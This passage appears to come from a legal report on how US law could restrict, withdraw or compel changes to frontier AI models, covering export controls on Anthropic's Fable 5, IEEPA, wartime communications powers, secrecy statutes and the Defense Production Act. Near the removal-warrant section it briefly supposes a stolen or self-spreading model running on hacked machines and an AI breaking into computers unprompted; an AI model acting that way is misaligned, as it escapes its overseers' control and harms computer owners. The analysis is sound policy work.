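Whether these rules apply to Fable 5 depends on what Commerce was controlling. The best candidate is the model's weights. Anthropic possesses them, someone could copy them and send them abroad, and the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had put the weights of some advanced models on the control list. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, but Section 744.22 covers unlisted items, so Commerce did not need an enforced listing to send a letter about weights. However, such a letter would have restricted Anthropic's foreign staff but not its customers.

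Lutnick's letter named the models themselves. Mayer Brown believes this would be the first time Commerce has treated an AI model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. ECRA defines technology as information "necessary" (the regulations say "required") for the development, production or use of another item, and Lutnick did not identify that item. A government lawyer might answer that a model is software, which the rules also cover. That would make the deemed-export theory harder to sustain, because the rule on releases inside the United States covers technology and source code but expressly excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The rule would then not apply to foreign customers in the country.

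The third candidate is the model's answers. Rozenshtein suggested that an answer useful for a cyberattack might itself count as technology, since it could be information necessary to develop or use hacking tools that the regulations already cover. This theory avoids the question of whether the user has received anything. But it supports controlling only those answers, and most people were asking Fable 5 for help with their work. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick's letter mentioned neither individual answers nor the controlled items they might help someone build. To justify a ban on all foreign use on this basis, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers, which is the factual point the two sides disputed.

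The Harvard essay also raises a possible defence for Anthropic under section 734.7, which exempts software that its makers have distributed widely. The defence looks weak for the model weights, which Anthropic has kept private.

### Does using a model count as an export?

Foreign customers had only remote access to Fable 5. In three advisory opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown says that companies across the industry have relied on these opinions, and that the opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026. When it issued a 2016 rule, BIS similarly explained that a foreign person who merely has potential access to technology has not received a release of it, because nothing has revealed the technology to them.

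Congress seems to have understood the law similarly. On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Its sponsor, Representative Mike Lawler, told the House that under current law export controls "do not apply to remote access of items", as the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) shows. The bill would let Commerce regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network if the secretary finds that the use could pose a serious risk to national security. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would also add remote access to the paragraph of ECRA that lets BIS inform people they need a licence. That paragraph now mentions only exports, yet five months after the House vote the government used it as if it already covered remote access. The bill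 went to the Senate Banking Committee, where a companion bill by Senator David McCormick was also waiting in June.

The government has answers to this. An advisory opinion is an agency's reading of its own rules, and the agency may change it, though courts usually expect an explanation. A bill that one chamber passes in 2026 is also poor evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators often vote to make explicit what they think a law may already allow. Much of the House debate was about Chinese companies renting advanced chips in foreign data centres, which is different from getting explanations from an AI model. However, one supporter listed access to tools for offensive cyber operations among the dangers the bill would address.

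The best argument for treating use as a release is distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The resulting copy is imperfect, but it can acquire much of the original's ability without anyone having access to the weights. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek have done this to its models. The government can argue that it makes little sense to control only the weights if a rival can extract the valuable part of the technology by querying the model.

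The Harvard essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering object code. The deemed-export rule excludes object code even though skilled engineers can, with difficulty, work backwards from it to something like the source code. By analogy, the essay argues, the mere possibility of distillation should not turn ordinary use into a release. The comparison is good but not conclusive, because distillation by determined rivals is an established practice and Commerce could produce evidence of it. Even then, the evidence would concern customers who send questions on an industrial scale and would have little bearing on ordinary users.

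Anthropic may have restricted more access than the order required. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", Gizmodo reported. If he is right, Anthropic could have blocked its foreign engineers' access to the model weights without cutting off its customers. A company given 90 minutes and threatened with prosecution was unlikely to try this.

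### Can a rule about named countries cover the whole world?

Even if using a model is an export, section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, and Lutnick applied it worldwide, including to Canadians and Kenyans. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls the worldwide requirement "without precedent".

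The government's argument would depend on the word "diversion". The rule concerns where an item may end up, which may differ from where the company first sends it. A Chinese military hacker could open an account in Toronto under a false name, and Anthropic had no way to detect this. Commerce might argue that if the company cannot tell which foreign users are dangerous, the risk applies to all of them.

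That is plausible for anonymous members of the public. It is much less plausible for people whose identity Anthropic had already checked, above all its own employees. On 26 June Commerce released those employees from the order, along with the staff of the approved institutions. Lutnick said safeguards were now in place, but Anthropic already knew who its employees were on 12 June, so the order could have exempted them from the start. The regulation's reference to "specific exports" also fits poorly with an order covering every export to everyone.

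Section 4817 has no list of countries, which may be why Lutnick cited it, but it limits the secretary to controlling technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection requires an interagency process involving the Defense, Energy and State departments, with a period for public comment. The section provides interim controls for technologies that have been through this process, so they appear to fill the gap between identifying a technology and publishing a full rule. That wording weakens any government argument that interim controls exist for cases too urgent for the process. Commerce named AI as a candidate in a 2018 request for comments, but the request only asked whether to identify it. Kessler's statement that no interagency review was necessary makes sense for a letter under section 744.22, but it does not obviously answer the objection under section 4817.

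Officials might have had a stronger legal basis in a related rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021), which restricted Americans' support for military-intelligence users in the listed countries. Running a model for a foreign military intelligence service closely resembles support, whether or not any technology crosses a border. But an order based on that rule would have had to focus on such users, and Lutnick's letter was about exports and transfers.

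### Congress asks questions and a customer sues

Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked twelve questions and requested answers by 26 June. They asked whether Commerce had followed the process for emerging technologies, what evidence it had of military-intelligence use, and whether other public models had the same ability. They also asked who would decide when to restore access and on what criteria, and whether any other developer had received such a letter from Commerce.

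Kessler's testimony in July showed how BIS might use the episode to press other developers to cooperate. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the spread of their models if they stay out of the voluntary process in Executive Order 14409. Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

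Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic that makes software for lawyers, challenged the order in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. The company employed developers in Canada and had built Fable 5 into its work. It described the harm as "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under ECRA and that no existing export classification covered access to a model in the cloud. The classification argument is the weaker one because section 744.22 applies to unlisted items. The claim that remote use is not an export at all was a greater threat to the government's case.

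Legion asked the judge to set the order aside. Commerce might have replied that the court had no power to consider whether it had exceeded its authority under ECRA, as it had argued in *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020) in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records that Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access. The judge therefore never had to decide, and Commerce's theory remains untested.

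### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

BIS addressed remote access again, this time with a published rule on chips that took effect on 19 November. Under the new section 744.24, a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to firms with headquarters or parent companies in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already serve such firms must obtain a licence within 90 days or face future restrictions, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

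To stop Chinese companies from using American chips over the internet, BIS attached conditions to the export and transfer of the chips. It did not declare that remote use is itself an export, which the June letter seems to assume. A future plaintiff would point this out, though it is hardly an admission that remote use is not an export, since the bureau may have wanted the more defensible approach for a permanent rule.

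The rule also formally removed the Biden-era control on model weights, which Commerce had never enforced. In June, Mayer Brown had suggested that BIS could instead publish technical thresholds for dangerous models and place them in a temporary category on the control list, known as 0Y521, so that every developer would know when it needed a licence. The November rule did neither. A developer whose model alarms the government could therefore still learn of a licence requirement by private letter, as Anthropic did. Because such letters are confidential, other developers may have received them without outsiders knowing.

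## Other US laws that might be used to stop or restrict a model

Export controls stopped Anthropic's American service in June 2026 only because the company could not tell American users from foreign ones. Officials who want to stop a model within the United States, or who doubt that the export-control theory would survive in court, would have to look to other federal law, which includes a sanctions statute, a wartime communications power, rules on patent and nuclear secrecy, and the ordinary powers of judges.

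### IEEPA and foreign customers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the statute behind most American economic sanctions. To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* requires a new declaration for each new threat. President Obama declared an emergency in 2015 over malicious cyber activity from abroad. According to the Institute for Law & AI, President Biden relied on that emergency in 2023 when he told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers. A later president might rely on it to act against a model that helps foreign hackers, but would probably need a new declaration to act against one that helps foreign terrorists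 make a pathogen.

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president can declare an emergency without anyone's prior approval. The president signs an order, names the statutes to be used, sends the order to Congress and publishes it. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents usually do. The first IEEPA emergency, declared over the hostage crisis in Iran, has lasted more than four decades. Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, which the president can veto. IEEPA also requires the president to consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance" and to report immediately on why the measures are necessary, but a prepared White House could complete all these steps in a day.

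The president could then prohibit nearly any dealing in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. That could include selling access to a model abroad or sending its weights to a foreign data centre. The U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* also lets the president block such dealings during an investigation, while the facts of an incident are still in dispute. A developer that obeys in good faith is protected from lawsuits, including those from customers it cuts off. The penalties for disobedience resemble those for export violations.

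A complete shutdown is harder to justify, because officials would need a foreign interest in what the developer sells to Americans. They could point to foreign investors in the company or foreign customers who use the same servers, and IEEPA's phrase "any interest" is broad. But owning shares in a company is different from owning its model, and a foreign customer has no stake in an American customer's subscription. If such links were enough, a president could use IEEPA to control almost any large American company. A court would probably want clearer evidence that Congress intended that.

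### The exemption for information

Even an order limited to foreigners could fail, because Congress has barred presidents from using IEEPA to regulate, directly or indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials". The exemption covers publications, films, photographs and news feeds, in any format. It helped defeat the first Trump administration's 2020 attempt to ban the video app TikTok. Federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia found that the ban would indirectly regulate the material that users exchanged, although the government argued that it was regulating business transactions.

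People also use AI models to obtain text and images. Harvard Law Review noted that Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued over the June order, argued that the exemption should protect Fable 5. The government's best reply is that Treasury's sanctions regulations protect only material that already exists when the parties make a deal. On this reading, a finished film qualifies but a model's answer does not, because the model generates it after the customer asks. The distinction is sensible, but it comes from Treasury's regulations, and since 2024 judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

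Model weights do exist beforehand, but nobody can read them as they would a book. The Institute for Law & AI considers it unsettled whether the exemption covers them. Congress also denied the exemption to certain exports controlled for national security reasons, but it defined them by reference to a law it repealed in 2018. If a court treated the current export-control statute as that law's replacement, Commerce could strengthen its case by listing weights as a controlled item. However, it has abandoned the Biden-era control on them.

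### What the tariff ruling changed

In February 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that one of IEEPA's most flexible phrases, the power to "regulate … importation", does not authorise tariffs. President Trump had relied on it to impose tariffs of at least 10% on goods from all trading partners. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that a tariff is a tax, that Congress is explicit when it lets a president impose one, and that no earlier president had found this power in IEEPA.

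The Court's ruling would have little effect on an order to cut off foreign users. The Court described blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as ordinary uses of the Act, and such an order would prohibit transactions. The Court did not decide how far the power to regulate imports extends.

The ruling is a greater problem for a president who relies on the word "regulate" to create a new regulatory system, such as one requiring every developer with foreign customers to pass a government safety test. Officials would argue that a power to ban a sale must include the milder power to allow it on conditions. The government made a similar argument for tariffs and lost, because the Court considered a tax different in kind from a ban. The argument is stronger here because safety conditions are not taxes and IEEPA expressly mentions licences. However, Roberts and two other justices also applied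 the major questions doctrine, counting the tariffs' novelty and economic importance against the president, and refused to make an exception for emergency statutes. The same reasoning could apply to a licensing system for the whole AI industry, which would also be new and economically important.

### Models from adversary countries

IEEPA also supports rules on technology entering the United States. In May 2019, President Trump's Executive Order 13873 declared an emergency over foreign adversaries' ability to exploit weaknesses in information and communications technology. The Congressional Research Service's *The Information and Communications Technology and Services (ICTS) Rule and Review Process* (2023) listed the adversaries as China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Maduro regime in Venezuela. The Commerce Department's *ICTS Transaction Review Rule* (2024) lets the Commerce secretary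 prohibit the purchase, import or use of technology, including AI, if it poses an unacceptable risk and was designed, made or supplied by someone under an adversary's control or jurisdiction.

These rules give officials a fairly clear legal route against a Chinese company's online model. In June 2024 Commerce used them to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. A ban would be much less effective against an open model such as Kimi K2.7, whose weights Americans may already have downloaded. The commerce secretary could forbid them to use the model but would have trouble finding the people who had it.

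The rules fit an American developer badly, though one definition might allow their use. They treat an adversary's citizens as under its jurisdiction anywhere in the world, unless they are also US citizens or permanent residents. Commerce treats technology as supplied by such a person if that person maintains or updates it. Read literally, this could cover a California laboratory's model because a Chinese engineer on a work visa helps maintain it. The secretary would still have to show that the arrangement posed an unacceptable risk. Evidence that the engineer was spying might be enough, but nationality alone would be a poor basis for shutting down an American product.

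The ordinary procedure is also too slow for an emergency. Other agencies get 21 days to comment on the secretary's assessment, and the company gets 30 days to respond to an initial decision. The secretary normally has 180 days after serving the initial decision to make a final one. The secretary can depart from these steps if following all of them would probably cause "unusual and extraordinary harm" to national security, but the departure must be tailored to preventing that harm.

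### Radio and wire: section 706 of the Communications Act

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. § 606) does not require any foreign interest. It contains separate powers over radio and wire communications.

The radio power, in subsection (c), lets the president close radio stations or let a government department use them, with compensation for the owners, after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a disaster or another national emergency. The power also covers devices that emit electromagnetic radiation in a wide range of frequencies and are "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Computers emit such radiation, and the Institute for Law & AI thinks the definition could arguably include most of the servers and data centres behind AI systems.

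That argument is weak. Congress added the wording about navigational aids in 1951, when defence planners worried that enemy bombers would follow American radio signals to their targets. A server that sends driving directions over the internet does not emit a signal that an aircraft could follow. The president could more plausibly close a data centre's radio links, but the model would remain available over fibre-optic cable.

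The wire power, in subsection (d), fits an online model better. The president can close "any facility or station for wire communication", and the Act defines wire communication to include the equipment and services incidental to sending signals by cable. A data centre's network connections probably qualify. The government could argue that the servers running the model do too, since customers pay to receive their answers over those connections. The developer would reply that the servers produce the answers rather than transmit them. The government might not need to win that point, because closing the connections would cut off every remote user, though it would also cut off other companies that use them.

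The wire power in section 706 is hard to use because the president must first proclaim a war or a threat of war. An ordinary national emergency is not enough. A foreign state's cyberattack might justify such a proclamation, but an American criminal's misuse of a chatbot would not. The fine for a company that disobeys is only $5,000, although individuals risk up to a year in prison. President Franklin Roosevelt used the radio power after the attack on Pearl Harbor, but applying section 706 to AI would be unprecedented.

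### Patent secrecy and nuclear secrets

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 can restrict what a developer publishes. Under the Act, the patent office shows sensitive patent applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office orders the applicant to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. The order lasts up to a year and is renewable. Anyone who knowingly breaks it risks two years in prison. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received an order covering an encryption device. The government withdrew the order after he protested publicly.

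An application describing a new way to train AI could prompt a similar order. But the Act applies only to inventions for which someone seeks a patent, and a developer that relies on trade secrets may never seek one. An order would probably not prevent the developer from running its model, as long as it kept the invention secret. The Act is therefore better suited to stopping the publication of a research paper than to withdrawing a product.

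The Atomic Energy Act automatically treats all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons as "restricted data" unless the government has declassified it. Even a design that a private person works out from published physics may qualify, so lawyers call such information "born secret". The Institute for Law & AI suggests that an advanced model might also infer restricted data from public sources. It is a crime to disclose restricted data with reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The attorney general can ask a court to block a disclosure in advance.

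In 1979, the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication. The magazine appealed on free-speech grounds, and the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court decided whether the injunction was constitutional.

The Act would best support an order requiring an AI developer to block answers about nuclear weapons, or to withhold the weights of a model that gives them. The developer might argue that it had no reason to believe its model would help an enemy, but a specific warning from the Energy Department would make that defence much harder. If the developer could reliably block the dangerous answers, the Act would give a judge little reason to order the whole model withdrawn.

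### Court orders against a developer

Federal laws against biological and chemical weapons also allow the government to seek injunctions. The biological weapons law forbids knowingly helping a foreign state or any organisation to develop such a weapon. The chemical weapons law forbids knowingly helping anyone to develop a chemical weapon, and a court can also stop preparations for an offence. A judge can issue a temporary order within hours if the danger is immediate.

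The word "knowingly" protects most developers, who do not know what each customer intends. That would change if officials showed a company that a particular customer was using its model to make nerve gas and the company left the account open. Even then, the obvious remedy would be to close that account. The Institute for Law & AI found no precedent for using these laws to block a general technology because someone else might use it to make a weapon.

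The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, can take companies to court over unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. In several settlements, the FTC has required companies to delete models they had developed with illegally collected data. A model that leaked its users' medical records would be closer to the agency's usual work than one that helped strangers attack a power station. A contested case could also take far longer than the emergency.

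### Deleting a copy by warrant

An order to a developer accomplishes little if a copy of its model is running on machines the developer does not control. The government has removed hostile software from private computers before. In April 2021 the FBI announced that it had used a warrant from a Texas court to enter hundreds of hacked Microsoft Exchange email servers. Agents copied the hackers' back doors and deleted them, in many cases before the owners knew. In January 2025 the Justice Department announced that a similar operation had removed PlugX, spying software used by Chinese state-backed hackers, from more than 4,000 American computers.

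These operations rely on a 2016 change to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. In certain hacking investigations, one judge can now authorise remote searches of damaged computers in five or more court districts. If a stolen or self-spreading model were running on hacked American machines, this power would probably be the government's best existing tool. Officials would not need to declare an emergency or show a foreign link to use it.

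Agents would still need probable cause to believe that someone had committed a crime. That could be difficult to show if an AI system broke into the computers without anyone telling it to, because the hacking statute punishes people who act knowingly or intentionally. Agents would also have to find every copy, and an American warrant does not authorise them to enter a server abroad. The PlugX malware was easier to remove than a model might be, because it had a built-in command to delete itself. A removal warrant is no use if the developer is running the model lawfully on its own servers.

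For a purely domestic threat, such as an American extremist using an American model to attack hospitals, officials would depend mainly on the courts. None of the laws in the table clearly lets them withdraw a lawful general-purpose model from the American public.

| Law | Domestic-only threat | Threat with a foreign link |
|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | Not available | Ban on dealings with foreign customers, possibly within a day |
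| Rules under Executive Order 13873 | Not available | Ban on models from adversary countries, usually after months |
| Section 706, radio power | Available in a national emergency, but a poor fit for data centres | Same |
| Section 706, wire power | Not available without a war or threat of war | Closure of network connections after a proclamation of war or threat of war |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Secrecy for inventions in patent applications; probably cannot stop use of a model | Same |
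| Atomic Energy Act | Injunction against disclosing nuclear weapons data that could injure the United States | Same, and also where disclosure would help a foreign nation |
| Biological and chemical weapons laws | Injunction against knowing assistance | Same |
| FTC Act | Injunction against unfair practices that injure consumers | Same |
| Removal warrants | Deletion of copies from hacked computers | Same, but only for computers in the United States |

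## Compelling a developer to supply or change its models

If hackers shut down hospitals across several states, officials may want a developer to supply a model that finds software flaws, the computing power to run it on thousands of systems, and permission to use it in ways the developer's terms forbid. The main American law for such demands is Title I of the Defense Production Act. Congress passed the Act in September 1950, early in the Korean War, to get metals and machinery to the armed forces ahead of civilian buyers.

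### What Title I authorises

The core of Title I is a single sentence in the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, section 4511(a) of title 50. It lets the president require companies to perform defence contracts ahead of their other work. To assure that priority, the president can also make anyone capable of performing such a contract accept it. The president can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions seem necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence. The sentence excludes employment contracts, so the government cannot use Title I to conscript a company's engineers.

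The Act defines national defence broadly, to include homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Its definition of facilities covers most buildings and the services connected with using them, which would include a data centre. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complained that presidents of both parties have expanded what counts as defence and so turned the Act into a general-purpose economic tool. President Trump also invoked the Act for a more conventional purpose in June 2026, to rebuild weapons stocks depleted by the war with Iran, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026).

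Under section 4511(b), the president must make two findings before using Title I to control how a material is generally distributed in the civilian market. The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. The second is that the government cannot meet its defence needs in another way without causing significant disruption and hardship in that market. A single priority order to one company would not need these findings.

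### How a rated order works

The government usually uses Title I by placing a rated order, a contract or purchase order that a company must perform ahead of its other work. The president has delegated the power over most industrial goods and services to the Commerce Department, which runs the system under part 700 of its regulations. Commerce lets other departments, including Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, place rated orders for approved programmes. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Priorities and Allocations* describes two ratings. DO orders take precedence over unrated orders, and DX orders, which the Pentagon reserves for a few programmes of the highest importance, take precedence over both.

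A valid order must include its rating, a specific delivery date ("as soon as possible" does not count), an authorised signature and a statement that the company must follow the regulations. *Extension of priority ratings*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), then requires the company to place rated orders with its own suppliers for whatever it needs to fill the order. An order to an AI developer could therefore lead to a rated order for the cloud company that rents it chips.

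The deadlines below come from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019). Commerce amended the regulations in July 2024 but kept the procedure for emergency orders, as a later edition of the Code shows.

| Order | Time to accept or reject |
|---|---|
| DO | 15 working days |
| DX | 10 working days |
| Emergency order, after a hazard has struck | The time stated in the order, at least 6 hours |
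| Emergency order, before an imminent hazard | The time stated in the order, at least 12 hours |

The hazard can be man-made, so a large cyberattack would probably qualify. Even the shortest deadline is six hours, four times the 90 minutes Anthropic had to obey the export-control letter of June 2026.

A company must normally accept a rated order, and may not charge more for it or impose worse terms than it would on a comparable customer. If it cannot meet the delivery date, it must reject the order and offer the earliest date it can meet. Section 700.13(c) also lets it refuse for several other reasons, three of which matter most to an AI developer:

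- the buyer will not meet the company's "regularly established terms of sale or payment";
- the order is for an item the company does not supply or a service it does not perform;
- the company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years.

These are default rules, and Commerce can direct otherwise.

Wilful disobedience is a crime. The maximum penalties are a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, the same as for refusing a demand for information under the Act. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but the prospect of prison may persuade its executives to comply. The government can also ask a court for an injunction. A company that defied one would be in contempt, and a judge could impose daily fines large enough to harm it financially.

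Under section 707 of the Act, a company that obeys an order is not liable to customers whose orders it delays or cancels as a result, even if a court later finds the government's order invalid. During the Vietnam War, McDonnell Douglas delivered airliners late because the government wanted military work done first, often without issuing a formal order. Eastern Air Lines sued, and a jury awarded it more than $24 million. In 1976 a federal appeals court threw out the award, holding that the Act could also protect a company that had complied with informal requests. But section 707 does not oblige the government to reimburse a company for its losses, as the Supreme Court said in *Hercules v. United States* (1996), when manufacturers of the herbicide Agent Orange tried to recover the cost of settling veterans' claims.

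### First place in the queue

The government can most easily defend a demand for faster access to a model the developer already sells. Suppose CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, needs to check the software of 5,000 hospitals, and the developer's service is running at capacity. A rated order would put the agency's requests ahead of everyone else's, at the usual price and terms.

The government would argue that this is what Title I is for. Rozenshtein calls the priority power the Act's "workhorse" and notes that agencies regularly use it for defence purchases, including software and IT services. The developer could reply that it lacks the capacity to finish by the date in the order, but that would only entitle it to offer a later date, and it would have little chance of resisting the order altogether.

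A developer would have a stronger case for refusing if officials wanted a model it had not released. It could say that it keeps the model for its own use and has never filled an order for it. The Commerce Department could still direct it to accept the order, but the developer could then reasonably argue that the government was demanding a new product, which is much harder to justify under Title I of the Defense Production Act.

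### A share of the company's computing power

An agency may instead want to use the developer's computers, perhaps to run its own classified software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer controls 100,000 AI chips. It uses 60,000 to serve customers, 30,000 to train its next model and 10,000 for experiments. The agency wants 15,000 chips for 30 days, or 10.8 million chip-hours. At $3 per chip-hour, the government would owe the developer $32.4 million.

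Taking all 15,000 chips from customers would remove a quarter of the company's revenue-earning capacity. Taking them from training would halve the training fleet for a month and delay the new model by about 15 days. If competitors were close behind, the delay might cost the company more than the government paid for the chips.

If the developer sells only the use of its models, it could refuse an ordinary rated order for the training chips because it does not rent out computers and holds those chips solely for its own use. Officials could instead place the order with a cloud company, which does rent out chips, or use the allocation power.

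The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* provides for three kinds of allocation order. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders it has not yet received. An allotment limits how much of something may go to a particular use. A directive requires a company to do or refrain from doing something, such as diverting its facilities to another purpose. Under the eCFR's *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order*, a company must accept any allocation order it receives. Unlike the rule for rated orders, this rule does not list permitted grounds for refusal.

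Commerce's own regulations limit allocation to cases in which rated orders cannot meet the need or would badly disrupt the economy. They also require officials to spread the burden fairly among suppliers and not to take a disproportionate share of any company's civilian market. For example, if three developers had 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 chips and the government needed 15,000, or 2.5% of the total, an even-handed set of orders would take 2,500, 5,000 and 7,500 chips respectively.

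A temporary set-aside of that size would probably survive a challenge if the government could show a real shortage. The developer would have a much better case if the government took 15,000 chips from it and none from its rivals. Even then, it would have few precedents to cite, because the government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Rozenshtein makes this point, citing James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces.

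### The same model without contractual limits

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act more ambitiously, to get Claude without Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and threatened to invoke the Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by 27 February.

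Anthropic refused, the deadline passed, and the Pentagon did not issue a DPA order. Instead it blacklisted the company as a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein pointed out that the two approaches are hard to reconcile, because one treats Anthropic's technology as essential to national defence and the other treats the company as a danger to it. He also thought that Hegseth might not need a sound legal case if the threat alone was credible enough to make Anthropic give way, but the threat failed.

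If the Pentagon had gone ahead and argued that it wanted the same model on new terms, Anthropic's best answer under the rated-order rules would have been that its restrictions are among its regularly established terms, which a buyer must accept. But Commerce can override that ground for refusal, and Anthropic has said since 2024 that it may relax some usage rules for selected government agencies. Anthropic kept its prohibitions on weapons and domestic surveillance when it announced that policy, however, so it could argue that those terms were firmly established.

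The government could avoid much of this argument by using the allocation power, which lets the president distribute services "upon such conditions" as seem necessary. It might also point to section 104 of the Act, which bars the use of Title I to make a private person help with chemical or biological warfare unless the president or a cabinet-level official authorises it. Congress could have given similar protection to companies that object to autonomous weapons, but it has not.

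Anthropic would reply that the Pentagon had other suppliers of AI. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted its terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had done so for classified work too. If the Pentagon could buy what it needed elsewhere, the Commerce Department's regulations would seem to rule out allocation. The Pentagon would have to show that Claude could do something important that the other models could not.

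Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the DPA applies to AI, told Rozenshtein's readers that neither side's argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation language arguably favours the government. That seems right about the statute, but the regulations help Anthropic more than this suggests, and an agency generally has to follow its own rules until it changes them. On the facts of February 2026, the outcome would probably have depended on whether the Pentagon could prove a shortage.

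Winning might also have gained the Pentagon less than it hoped. Removing a contract clause does not change a model's weights, so a model trained to refuse certain tasks may still refuse them.

### A retrained model

The government might therefore order the developer to train the refusals out. It would argue that the developer is plainly "capable" of the work, which is the statute's term. It could add that the Act's definition of services includes the development of a critical technology item. According to Baker, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the Department of Homeland Security already hold that a company can be made to accept a contract for something it does not ordinarily make.

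Baker disagrees, arguing that Congress would have stated such a power clearly. The wording of section 4511(a) supports this objection. Congress allowed the president to compel companies to accept contracts in order to assure those contracts' priority, which suggests that it wanted to stop companies from avoiding priority orders by turning down government business. A company asked to build something new is not avoiding a priority order in this way. Courts also tend to be sceptical when officials claim a sweeping power based on unclear wording, as the Supreme Court was in the tariff case.

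The government's best reply may be that the developer already adapts its models for government customers. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies. These models refuse less often when they handle classified material, and officials could cite them as evidence that Anthropic already provides this service. Anthropic would answer that agreeing to make some changes for a customer does not mean offering to make any change the customer wants, including changes it objects to. That distinction favours Anthropic, but a developer that did a lot of custom training for the Pentagon would find it harder to maintain.

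Two disputes over locked iPhones are the closest precedents for compelled software work. The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders needed to carry out their other powers. In October 2015 prosecutors asked a court in Brooklyn to make Apple extract data from a drug suspect's phone. The phone ran an old operating system, so Apple could have done this without writing new software, and the company had helped in dozens of similar cases. Magistrate Judge James Orenstein nevertheless refused on 29 February 2016, writing that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer" (quoted in Rozenshtein).

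After a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, the FBI wanted a version of Apple's operating system without the features that stop someone from guessing a passcode over and over. A magistrate judge ordered Apple to write it. Apple estimated that the job would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, and objected that the software would put other customers at risk. The government dropped the case in March 2016, before any higher court ruled.

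The government would have a stronger case under the DPA than under the All Writs Act, because Congress passed the DPA specifically to let presidents give orders to industry, whereas the All Writs Act fills gaps in other laws. But Orenstein's reasoning could still weaken the government's case if a court agreed with Baker that Congress never gave the president the power to demand new products. Apple's other objection also applies, since a version of Claude without its safeguards would be dangerous if stolen, much as Apple feared its unlocking software would be.

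Such an order would also be hard to carry out. Because Title I excludes employment contracts, engineers who object to the work can resign, and officials may struggle to tell whether those who stay are doing their best. Retraining can change a model's behaviour in ways nobody intended, so the government might not get the model it wanted even from a willing company. Anthropic would have the stronger case against forced retraining, and might add a free-speech claim that the order compelled it to express values it rejects.

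### Can a supply law order a company to stop?

In September 2026 President Trump said the government already had the power to rein in AI threats, citing the DPA and existing national security laws. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reported the remark and experts' warnings that nobody had tested such laws against frontier models. To contain a dangerous model, a president would usually need to stop something, and Title I of the DPA seems at first a strange law for that.

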